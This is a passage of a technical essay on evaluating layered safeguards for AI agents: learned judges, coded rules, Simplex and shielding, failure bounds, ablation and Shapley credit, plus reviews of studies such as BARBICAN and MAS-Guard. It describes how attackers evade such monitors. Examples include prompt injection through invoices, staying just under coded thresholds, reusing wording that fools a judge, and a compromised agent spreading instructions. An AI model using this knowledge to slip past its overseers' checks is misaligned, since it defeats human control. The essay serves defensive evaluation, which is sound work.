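The evidence on whether to buy the judge from another vendor is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors correlate substantially more when the models share a developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found that sharing a vendor made almost no difference among leading models, with an average correlation of 0.42 across vendors and 0.40 among three Google models. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. But a weak judge can make too many errors to be worth adding, even if they differ from the other judges' errors. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while the three models from OpenAI,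 Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% by themselves.

Using more capable models may not prevent learned components from failing together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Using a different kind of judge may not prevent it either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, and only small gains from using one after the other.

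These experiments gave several models the same question, but a planner and a judge do different jobs, so the correlations don't transfer directly. Still, if the planner takes "hold the deposit until we've talked" to mean that it can pay after the next phone call, a judge from the same model family seems more likely than average to accept that reading. The judge's overall miss rate would then understate how often it misses this planner's mistakes.

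Giving the planner and the judge different information may do more to keep them from failing together than using models from different companies. If a sentence in the invoice hijacks the planner, it can't also hijack a judge that never reads the invoice, even if both run on the same model. Separating their inputs doesn't help when the manager's own message is ambiguous, because both have to read it.

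The office can at least measure the overlap by running the same harmful payments through both parts and counting those that both miss. Aircraft engineers can't do this when they need extremely low failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at those rates.

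### Retries and chosen inputs

Independence also matters when an attacker tries more than once. The earlier formula for retries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also applies to the pair, with *p* as the share of harmful payments that both the code and the judge miss. The probability that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 46% if *p* is 3%, and 96% if *p* is 15%.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose there are 20 kinds of fraudulent invoice, and the judge always misses one kind and always catches the rest. Its miss rate is 5%, so the formula again gives 64% for 20 attempts. But an attacker who picks one kind at random and keeps resending it has a 5% chance however often they try, while one who sends one of each kind is certain to succeed. That attacker can then reuse the kind that worked until someone fixes the judge.

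An attacker who knows the coded rules can also avoid payments that the code would block. If a payment over $500 needs confirmation, the attacker asks for $499. Only payments that the code misses then reach the judge, so each attempt succeeds with probability 15% if the code's and judge's misses are independent, and 75% if the code also misses everything the judge misses. The code still limits what the attacker can steal, but the attacker's chance of success is no longer 3%.

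All these miss rates are averages over some collection of attacks. The average can predict ordinary mistakes reasonably well if the tests resemble the office's normal work. Against an attacker who chooses the inputs, the average matters less than whether any payment gets past both parts and how long it takes to find one.

### Guarding a part that nobody can verify

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published the *Simplex architecture*, a design that stays safe even if its most complicated part fails in unexpected ways. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting problem. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast one runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. The wrapper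 then checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

A command to an aircraft is harder to check, because software often can't tell whether it is correct. It is easier to check whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that a simple, verified controller could handle, so Simplex checks that and rejects the command if it might not. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated controller should keep the plane within limits that a second controller can manage. The second controller uses methods from the Boeing 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years.

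Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complicated part can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one runs in time and works despite those faults. If they do, the learned part improves performance but adds no safety for the property that the simple part protects. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the simple controller as giving up capability so that engineers can analyse it.

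This is attractive for AI because companies often replace models. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the hope that a safety argument can rest on the gate alone and so need not be repeated when the model changes. But it warns that a common way of certifying such gates violates the conditions for this. Relying on a measured miss rate could also lose the benefit. If the office measured how often its judge misses one planner's bad payments, a new planner that makes different mistakes could change that rate.

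Simplex also needs a safe fallback. The office can usually hold a payment until the manager has looked at it, but it has no comparable fallback once the agent has emailed out a confidential file. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting Simplex to language-model agents as an open problem, partly because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and by not following protocols. For the office, the hard part is writing down which states are safe. An aircraft's speed and angle largely show whether it can recover, but no similar measurements show whether the manager wanted a payment.

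*Shielding* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues start from a formal safety rule and a rough description of what the environment can do. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst move the description allows and the system responds. An algorithm finds all the states from which the system can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of them. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it.

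In their example, a water tank holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds at the full rate could fill the tank, and closing the valve early would break the three-second rule. Unlike a limit on individual payments, a shield for the office could refuse a large payment on the 20th because the bills still to come might leave too little for salaries on the 30th.

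Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield enforces the safety rule whatever the learner does, and that it forbids an action only if some environment that fits the description could then cause a violation. The guarantee depends on the description of the environment being right. If water can flow into the tank at 3 litres per second, faster than the description allows, the tank may overflow even though the shield works as designed.

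Researchers have since tried to relax these requirements. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with environments whose behaviour is not known exactly, and *MENTOR* (2026) applies shielding to language-model agents that use tools. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) uses several checks to judge the meaning of changes that agents propose to cloud systems. Code enforces the approval procedure, but confidence in the judgments is still probabilistic.

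### When the simple part may be perfect

Simplex and shielding rely on the simple part being correct. Littlewood and Rushby work out what engineers can claim when the simple part is only probably correct. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

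Let *p*A be the probability that the complicated system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it needs to act, and let *p*B be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one such occasion on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

Both systems can fail together only if the complicated one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complicated one does. Whether the simple system is perfect is a fixed fact about its whole design, so a failure of the complicated one on a particular occasion doesn't change the probability that the simple one is perfect. The probability that the complicated system fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

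If the office's judge misses 10% of payments to unapproved accounts, and there is a 1% chance that the code comparing account numbers has a flaw that could let one through, the bound is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. The 1% is the chance that such a flaw exists, not the share of payments the code misses. The office therefore has a 99% chance of having a system that never makes this kind of mistake, and a 1% chance of having one that could miss as many as one such payment in ten.

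Knight and Leveson's result doesn't undermine this bound, because the derivation already assumes that flawed code fails whenever the judge does. The result does rule out multiplying the miss rates of two judges, since neither can plausibly be perfect. It also rules out multiplying a judge's miss rate by that of code known to be incomplete. The fraud rules that miss 20% of harmful payments are certainly imperfect, so *p*B is 1 and the bound is the judge's miss rate of 15%, the same as the worst case in the table.

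Perfection here means never failing in the way that matters, and meeting a written specification does not guarantee that. The office can therefore use the bound for a narrow harm, such as paying an unapproved account, but hardly for fraud in general.

Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability *C* for causes that defeat both parts at once:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B

If there is a 1% chance that the vendor database is wrong in a way that defeats both the judge and the code, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Improving the judge would then make almost no difference, so the office would gain more by protecting the database.

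The office will also be unsure of the numbers. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, extends the analysis to this uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the office is 95% confident that the judge misses at most 10%, and 90% confident that the chance of a flaw in the code is at most 1%, it can be at least 85% confident in the bound of one in 1,000.

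The bound also assumes that the occasions arise at random. An attacker who can always find wording that fools the judge raises *p*A to 1, which raises the bound to 0.01, ten times higher than for ordinary mistakes. All the remaining protection comes from the code, because perfect code has no bad input for the attacker to find.

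## How to measure what one component contributes

To decide whether the judge is worth keeping, the office has to compare whole systems by the harm each would cause. A bound on how often the judge and the code fail together isn't enough, because the judge also blocks legitimate payments and better code might stop the same fraud.

### Two differences in expected harm

Let *H*(*S*) be the expected monthly harm from a system with components *S*. It includes harmful actions that go through (misses) and legitimate actions that the system blocks (false blocks):

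*H* = (expected misses × cost of a miss) + (expected false blocks × cost of a false block)

The judge's marginal contribution to the existing system is

*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* + judge)

Its advantage over the strongest deterministic substitute is

*H*(*S* + substitute) − *H*(*S* + judge)

In both formulas, a positive result favours the judge.

Suppose 20 fraudulent invoices a month get past the office's existing rules and cost $500 each, so *H* is $10,000. Releasing a legitimate payment after a false block costs $5 in staff time. The judge catches 12 of the 20 and wrongly blocks 100 legitimate payments, which reduces the harm to 8 × $500 + 100 × $5 = $4,500. Its marginal contribution is therefore $5,500 a month.

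Then a programmer writes a rule that compares each invoice with the delivery records. The rule catches 14 of the 20 and wrongly blocks 20 legitimate payments. With the rule in place of the judge, the harm is 6 × $500 + 20 × $5 = $3,100, so the judge's advantage over the rule is −$1,400.

The office shouldn't necessarily drop the judge, though. Once the rule is running, it belongs to the existing system, and the office can work out the judge's marginal contribution again. If the judge catches 3 of the 6 invoices that the rule misses, at the price of 100 additional false blocks, the harm falls from $3,100 to $2,100. If it catches none of the 6, it costs the office $500 a month. (These figures leave out the price of running the judge and of writing the rule.)

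Many experiments report only the attack success rate, which leaves out false blocks. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) scored agents that handle emergency calls on both kinds of error. One defence was an instruction not to act when in doubt. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lowered the attack success rate from 3.7% to 0%. But the share of urgent test cases in which the agent failed to respond properly rose from 44.4% to 100%, and the average harm score rose from 1.00 to 1.80. The exact harm scores depend on how the researchers weighted the errors, but failing every urgent case would score badly under almost any weighting.

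### Removing a part, or adding it alone

Experimenters usually measure a component's contribution with an ablation, in which they remove the component and record what changes. This estimates the marginal contribution directly, as long as it is clear what counts as removing the component.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found a case where it didn't. They studied BARBICAN, a gateway that their own research group built to screen inputs to agents' tool calls for prompt injection. Its earlier stages decide the clear cases and send borderline ones to a learned classifier. In a test of 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the classifier.

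Switching the classifier off and allowing the borderline prompts changed 674 of the gateway's decisions, all but one for the worse. Leaving those prompts unresolved, which in this gateway usually means blocking them, changed 135 decisions. The gateway's own procedure for a missing classifier, which is to block everything that would have gone to it, changed only 12 decisions, all for the better.

They then left the classifier in place but replaced its output with a fixed label. Always using "malicious" produced the same 12 improvements, while always using "harmless" lost 140 correct decisions. The classifier's output could therefore affect at most 152 decisions. Most of the 674 came from the change in how the gateway handled the prompts.

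The classifier can look valuable in an ablation even though replacing it with a one-line rule, "block whatever reaches this stage", works slightly better. The earlier stages had already done most of the sorting, and about 97% of the borderline prompts were malicious. The gateway's release rules also kept every harmless borderline prompt blocked even when the classifier cleared it, so a perfect classifier couldn't have beaten the one-line rule. A much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions in the same position, but 1,015 in an earlier stage that helps decide which prompts count as borderline.

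This doesn't mean that a constant answer usually matches a model. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a gateway made of public classifiers, in which about 48% of the borderline prompts were malicious, and the learned classifier made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two constants. A constant is easy to try, but none of the evaluations of the 19 layered defences they reviewed included one, although 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating parts.

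Ablation also understates what components contribute when they catch some of the same cases. In the earlier example, the code misses 20% of harmful payments, the judge misses 15%, and the misses are independent. Together they stop 97 out of 100 harmful payments. The code alone stops 80, so removing the judge lets 17 more through. The judge alone stops 85, so removing the code lets 12 more through. Added together, the two ablations account for only 29 of the 97 stopped payments.

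Adding each part alone to an unprotected system has the opposite problem, because it counts payments that both parts can stop twice. The code stops 80 of the 100 payments and the judge stops 85, for a total of 165. This design also undervalues parts that work only in combination, such as a rule that enforces the judge's verdicts and does nothing without the judge.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) shows how much these simple comparisons can miss. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five common agent parts, including tool use, planning and memory, and measured how well the agents answered questions, not how safe they were. On school mathematics problems, a small Llama model got 22% right with tool use alone, 43% with tool use, structured reasoning and a prompt to check its own work, and 24% with all five parts. Comparing only the first and last results would suggest that the other four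 parts together add two percentage points, and would miss the 21-point gain from adding just two of them.

A component's contribution can also change with the model. When Liu added the self-checking prompt to tool use on a different set of questions, the small model's score fell, but the score of a Llama model about nine times larger rose. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all the combinations scored about the same. An office that upgrades its planner may therefore have to measure its checks again.

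### Testing every combination

With two parts, the experimenter can test all four versions of the system: neither part, the code alone, the judge alone, and both. This is a 2 × 2 factorial experiment. Let *v* be the harm that a version prevents compared with having neither part. The interaction term is

*v*(both) − *v*(code) − *v*(judge)

The interaction is negative when the parts overlap and positive when they prevent more together than the sum of their separate effects. If we count only the harmful payments stopped, the office's interaction is 97 − 80 − 85 = −68.

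This happens even though the misses are independent, because the office can stop each payment only once, so two good checks always overlap on this scale. If the experimenter multiplies miss rates instead, the predicted miss rate for the pair is 3%, which matches the actual rate, and there is no interaction. A reported interaction means little unless the experimenter also names the scale.

Moutesidis used this design to separate the effect of the reviewing model from that of the coded rules in the agent that hunts for security flaws. On one test application, adding the rules without the reviewer lowered the median share of reported findings that were real from 0.400 to 0.312. Adding them alongside the reviewer raised it from 0.444 to 0.500. These changes suggest a positive interaction, but the planned statistical test gave *p* = 0.72, so chance alone would produce an interaction at least as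 large as the measured one about 72% of the time. With only five runs of each version per application, the experiment could easily have missed a real interaction, as Moutesidis acknowledges.

A factorial experiment also can't measure a component that stays on throughout. In the same study, a separate set of coded filters ran in every version. The filters wrongly dismissed five genuine findings, and the reviewing model restored three of them. The filters' mistakes probably made the reviewer more valuable, but no version ran without the filters, so the experiment couldn't measure by how much.

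Turning each of three parts on or off gives eight versions to test. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight for a system that guards groups of cooperating agents. Model-based checks on the content of messages lowered the attack success rate by 5.4 percentage points when the agents had no other protection, and by 2.7 points when other model-based guards were already monitoring each agent.

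So a part's contribution depends on which parts are already there. The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, deals with this by averaging the contribution over every order in which someone could add the parts. For part *i* out of *n* parts, it is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* + *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other parts, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*, and ! means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. *Compositional RL* (2026) explains the first bracket as the fraction of all orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*.

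The office can add the two components in only two orders. If it adds the code first, the code stops 80 payments and the judge another 17. If it adds the judge first, the judge stops 85 and the code another 12. The code's Shapley value is the average of 80 and 12, which is 46, and the judge's is the average of 85 and 17, which is 51.

| Method | Credit to the code | Credit to the judge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
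| Add the part to an unprotected system | 80 | 85 | 165 |
| Remove the part from the complete system | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Shapley value | 46 | 51 | 97 |

The Shapley values add up to the 97 payments that the pair stops. *Compositional RL* lists this as one of four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The other three are that interchangeable parts get equal credit, a part that never changes any outcome gets none, and credits add up when several problems are combined into one. A part's Shapley value can be negative, as it was for planning in Liu's experiment.

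But the Shapley value is usually the wrong number for a purchasing decision. An office that already has the code gains 17 stopped payments by adding the judge. The Shapley value is higher, at 51, because half of the average comes from a system without the code, which the office would never run. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that a single number per part can't account for interaction, and defines each contribution relative to the parts already present. Testing every combination also becomes much more work as parts are added, because each new part doubles the number of versions, so five parts need 32 versions and ten need 1,024.

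### Rare harm and the price of a false block

Counting stopped payments was enough to compare these designs, but the office also has to deal with false blocks. Nearly all of its payments are legitimate, so even a tiny false-positive rate can block many of them.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated what share of alarms would be real for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. A small site might produce a million log records a day and suffer two break-ins that affect ten records each. A detector that catches all 20 of those records and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000 gives about 10 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the false-positive rate is one in 1,000, there are about 1,000 false alarms and only 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon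 start ignoring them.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If a share *p* of actions is harmful, and a check has false-negative rate *β* and false-positive rate *α*, then

P(harmful, given that the check blocked it) = *p*(1 − *β*) / [*p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*]

Now suppose the office's agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The judge catches 80 of the harmful actions and blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, while the code catches 50 and blocks 0.1%.

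| | Code | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 50 | 80 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 100 | about 500 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 33% | 14% |
| Total cost if a miss costs as much as 10 false blocks | 600 | 700 |
| Total cost if a miss costs as much as 50 false blocks | 2,600 | 1,500 |

The judge catches 30 more harmful actions and blocks about 400 more harmless ones, which is about 13.3 extra false blocks for each extra catch. So it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false block. An office that can't put a dollar figure on a leaked file may still be able to say whether the leak is worse than 13 needless delays.

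This break-even point depends heavily on how common harm is. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions are harmful, the judge catches 3 more of them but makes 400 more false blocks, so it is the better choice only if a miss is over 130 times as bad as a false block. In a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless actions, the expected difference in false blocks is less than one, so the judge looks better under almost any weighting of the two errors. Many test sets, including BARBICAN's, are half attacks.

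The break-even point also changes if the office keeps the code and adds the judge. If the code and the judge make independent errors, together they catch 90 harmful actions, 40 more than the code alone, with about 500 extra false blocks, or 12.5 per extra catch. If the judge catches everything the code catches, the gain is only 30 for the same number of false blocks, or nearly 17 per extra catch.

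Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the expected cost per action as

(1 − *p*)*α* + *Cpβ*

where *C* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false block. They define the value of one detector over another as the difference between their expected costs, which is the same comparison as the judge's advantage over its substitute.

Ulvila and Gaffney also calculated the value of adding a second detector. In their example, 43 of 660,000 network sessions are break-ins, and a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. One detector alone has an expected cost of 0.009 per session. Adding a different detector that is worse in every respect lowers this to about 0.005. Adding instead a static check that never raises false alarms, and that they assumed catches 30% of break-ins, lowers it to about 0.0065. A weak component can therefore be worth adding,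 at least when its errors are independent of the stronger component's, as they assume throughout.

In the same example, once more than about 0.7% of sessions are break-ins, treating every session as a break-in minimizes expected loss. For much the same reason, BARBICAN's classifier did worse than a rule that blocks everything, since nearly everything that reached the classifier was an attack.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning to decide whether a test is worth doing. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure. Doctors should then operate when the risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. In general the threshold is *t* = 1/(*C* + 1), and the *net benefit* of a test on *n* cases is

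(true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The last factor equals 1/*C*, so net benefit is catches minus false blocks, with each false block weighted by how bad it is relative to a miss. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false block, the judge scores 80 − 500/50 = 70 catches per 100,000 actions and the code scores 48. If it is 10 times as bad, the judge scores 30 and the code 40.

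A score can rank components wrongly if it ignores how serious each kind of error is. A common score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful case as riskier than a random harmless one. Ulvila and Gaffney reject it as a way to compare detectors because it leaves out the seriousness of errors and the share of harmful cases. BARBICAN's classifier had been running with a configuration error. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş corrected it, the classifier's area under the curve rose from 0.392, worse than guessing, to 0.855, but the gateway as a whole caught 41 fewer attacks. The corrected classifier answered "harmless" more often, and at its position in the pipeline, that answer could release only attacks.

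Giving every false block the same penalty is also a simplification. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of judges for security-testing agents, notes that a false alarm in that setting only sends a legitimate action to a human, but that many false alarms risk tiring the reviewers. The hundredth false alarm of the day may do more damage than the first, because by then the reviewer may be approving everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a more detailed scheme, in which actions can be safe, need approval or deserve blocking, and each combination of the correct label and the guard's decision has its own penalty.

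### When nothing goes wrong in the test

In Moutesidis's experiments, a decoy machine sat on the network outside the area the agent was supposed to test. The agent contacted it in none of 60 runs. This is reassuring, but if the true contact rate were 5%, there would still be a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of seeing no contact in 60 runs.

If each trial has probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below that value. For 60 runs, the limit is 5%. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 actions, the office needs about 3,000 trials without one. To show that it happens less than once in 100,000, the office needs about 300,000.

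The limit also applies only to the failure the tester measured. Moutesidis's agent never touched the decoy, but in 11 of 20 runs on one application its web crawler followed a link to an outside website.

Comparing two systems that rarely fail takes even more trials. If one lets through 1 harmful action in 1,000 and another lets through half as many, a standard test needs about 47,000 actions per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running the same actions through both systems greatly reduces the number needed, because the tester can then look only at the actions on which they disagree. BARBICAN's constant answer improved only 12 of 25,000 decisions, but all 12 differences went the same way, which would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 tries.

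Testers can also run the checks on a large batch of harmful actions, measure the miss rate, and weight it by how common harm is in practice. This is much faster than waiting for harmful actions to occur, but the result depends on which actions are in the batch. BARBICAN caught 80.7% of the attacks in its own test set and 31.2% of those in an independent one. Fixed attack sets also tend to overstate how well learned defences work, because real attackers can adapt to the defence they face.

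Small tests are particularly misleading when the office hopes to show that two systems are equally good. Suppose the judge catches 85 of 100 harmful payments and some cheaper code catches 83 of another 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from the code catching 12 percentage points fewer to it catching 8 points more, so the test was too small to rule out a serious drop in detection. The office therefore can't conclude that the code is just as good from the lack of a statistically significant difference.

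A *non-inferiority* test handles this by requiring the office to choose a margin, the largest loss it would accept, before it has any results, because someone who knows the result can always find a margin that fits it. If the margin is 5 points, the code passes only if the confidence interval rules out its catching more than 5 points fewer than the judge. How far the interval extends in the code's favour doesn't matter. Here the interval extends to 12 points fewer, so the code fails the test, although the office hasn't shown that the code is worse either.

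Moutesidis set such a limit in advance for the reviewing model and the coded rules combined. Together they had to keep at least 90% of the genuine findings, with 95% confidence. They kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but failed because the lower confidence bound was 87.5%. With 81 findings, they could have lost at most three and still passed. In an earlier experiment, Moutesidis found no significant difference in the share of known flaws that the agent reported with and without the review stage. Moutesidis had set no margin for that experiment and so didn't claim that the two setups were equivalent.

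Kachuee and colleagues required their guards to preserve utility, but used a weaker criterion. A guard passes if its measured utility is at or above the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded agent's utility. That interval is wider for smaller tests, so a guard can lose more utility and still pass. The criterion also does not account for uncertainty in the guard's own score. A fixed margin, such as two percentage points, would have made a small test harder to pass.

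## Experiments on learned judges

In three studies from 2026, researchers switched judges off or compared them with coded rules on the same cases. In all three, most of the benefit came from the judges. But a judge can look good because the rules beside it are weak, so it matters what those rules were meant to do and what information they received.

### A model that reviews security findings

The agent that Moutesidis studied attacks a web application, records the flaws it appears to have found, and delivers a report. Before the report goes out, a second model checks each finding against the captured evidence and can mark the finding false. Coded rules enforce these verdicts and can also mark a finding false or lower its severity rating on their own. Only the reviewing model can raise a rating, and it has to quote the evidence word for word.

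Moutesidis began with a 15-run pilot on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application. It compared the complete agent with four versions that each lacked one control, with three runs per version. Every complete run had a higher share of genuine findings than every run without the review, but this apparently clear result did not hold up when Moutesidis had a language model challenge the analysis.

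One problem with the pilot was that noise alone could explain its one complete separation between versions. Each version had three scores, and the six scores from a pair can be divided between the two versions in 20 ways. In two of those, every score for one version is higher than every score for the other, so noise will completely separate a given pair one time in ten. Five versions make ten pairs, so noise should produce about one complete separation.

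The scoring was also unreliable. Moutesidis had used keyword rules tuned to the titles of findings from those same 15 runs. A model that later graded the findings received only a summary of each one, and marked findings false when the proof was in another field. Correcting this moved the complete agent from the worst of the five versions to the best. Moutesidis discarded the pilot's comparisons and used it only to plan a better study.

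For that study, Moutesidis fixed the hypotheses, tests and scoring guide before the first run. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 attacked fresh copies of Juice Shop 20 times, ten with the review stage and ten without. The median number of discarded findings was two with review and zero without it (*p* = 0.00003). In the median run, 47.1% of reported findings were genuine with review and 35.3% without it (*p* = 0.0087). The two groups overlapped: the lowest share with review was 29.4%, and the highest without it was 47.6%.

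Discarding false findings probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Going by the medians, a run reported about eight genuine findings with review and about six without it, and discarding findings can't increase that number. Some of the gap might come from the reviewer restoring findings that other filters had wrongly dismissed. The agent may also have worked differently, because its instructions indicated whether review was on. Some of the gap may be chance.

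Removing the review stage also removed the agent's only way to withdraw a finding. Twice in the runs without review, the agent recognized that a finding was false but couldn't remove it. A simple "withdraw" command would have handled both cases, so the experiment somewhat overstates the benefit of the reviewing model.

The 40-run factorial experiment separated the effects of the reviewing model from those of the rules. The reviewer's verdicts discarded 29 findings, 11 without the rules and 18 with them. The rules could also mark findings false but never did in any of the 40 runs. A separate set of always-on filters discarded five more findings. Moutesidis found no interaction between the reviewer and the rules. Half of the runs used a second practice application, but they provided little information about precision because nearly every finding there was genuine in every version.

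The reviewer still let most false findings through. The version with only the reviewer caught 17.5% of them, and the complete version caught 22.6%. These rates imply that the complete version discarded 14 false findings, along with the 5 genuine ones that made it fail the 90% retention test. If missing a real security hole is more than about three times as bad as reading a false report, the reader would have been better off seeing all 19 findings. With only the reviewer, the agent discarded 10 false findings and 1 genuine one, a much better ratio but one based on very few cases.

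These counts also depend on Claude Opus, a model from the same family as the agent, which judged whether each of the 561 findings was genuine without knowing which version had produced it. If models in this family make the same mistakes, Opus may also reject genuine findings that the reviewer wrongly rejected, making the reviewer seem more accurate than it is. Moutesidis planned a human check of the same findings but had not yet carried it out. Both applications were practice targets, so the results may not apply to real applications.

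The coded rules also made serious mistakes. One attack that gave full administrator access received a middling severity rating because the rule that graded evidence could read only plain text, and the proof was in a structured format. When the agent resubmitted the finding with the proof attached, the duplicate filter discarded it. Each rule worked as designed, but together they left a critical flaw underrated.

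No rule in the system checked whether a flaw was real, and ordinary scanners would have been a poor substitute for the reviewer. In the pilot, the scanners bundled with the agent confirmed none of the exploits the agent found by probing the application directly. A program that replays each attack and checks the outcome might do better, but Moutesidis didn't test one.

### Which layer stops the attacks

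MAS-Guard, the system for groups of cooperating agents that Kachuee and colleagues built, has to stop deliberate attacks. It combines three kinds of protection:

- *Local judges* are prompts for a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters. They look for injected instructions in user messages and tool results, and check whether each proposed tool call fits the user's request.
- *Semantic checks* use a model to compare messages with a written description of what each agent may discuss and do.
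- *Deterministic checks* are code that enforces lists of permitted routes between agents, message formats and capabilities.

Kachuee and colleagues tested all eight combinations on an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra, with 6,615 attacks from six test sets.

| Local judges | Semantic checks | Deterministic checks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 27.1% |
| Off | Off | On | 26.4% |
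| Off | On | Off | 21.7% |
| Off | On | On | 22.0% |
| On | Off | Off | 7.8% |
| On | Off | On | 7.7% |
| On | On | Off | 5.1% |
| On | On | On | 4.8% |

The complete system lowers the attack success rate by 22.3 percentage points. The Shapley value can divide this reduction among the layers. The local judges remove 19.3 points when they come first, 18.7 after the deterministic checks, 16.6 after the semantic checks and 17.2 after both. Of the six possible orders, two put the local judges first, two put them last, and one gives each of the other cases. Their share is therefore

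19.3/3 + 18.7/6 + 16.6/6 + 17.2/3 = 18.05 points

The same calculation attributes 3.95 points to the semantic checks and 0.30 to the deterministic checks. Because 0.30 is smaller than the margins of error on the measured rates, the deterministic checks could easily have contributed nothing.

The cost in completed work was small. The complete system finished 48.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 50.0% for the unprotected agent.

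The split between the layers depends heavily on the attacks tested. More than a third came from OverThink, a test set in which a retrieved document contains a decoy puzzle meant to make the agent waste computing time. For these attacks, Kachuee and colleagues gave the semantic checks nothing to enforce, and the code had only basic settings for a single agent. The local judges lowered the attacks' success rate from 34.5% to 0%, which accounts for about 12.1 of the 22.3 points.

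Recalculating the Shapley values from the rates for each test set gives quite different results:

| Attacks counted | Total reduction | Local judges | Semantic checks | Deterministic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six test sets | 22.3 | 18.05 | 3.95 | 0.30 |
| Five sets, without OverThink | 15.6 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| Four sets with several agents | 8.9 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| ACIArena only | 13.0 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 1.3 |

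In ACIArena, a compromised agent tries to spread harmful instructions to the others. One compromised agent added a real person's name to its code as a copyright notice and tried to persuade the other agents to keep it. The local judges don't check messages between agents, so they hardly helped. The semantic checks did much better, because the policy for these tests prohibited leaking private identities.

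So a builder can't tell from the local judges' 18.05 points which layer matters most. An office with one agent that reads many outside documents faces attacks more like those in OverThink, while a company with many agents that share confidential records faces attacks closer to those in ACIArena.

The deterministic checks contribute little in every row, even when the mix of attacks changes. Kachuee and colleagues explain that many of the attacks used permitted routes, valid formats and tools that the agents were allowed to use. They also switched off the capability check in one test set because tool names didn't reliably indicate what the tools could do.

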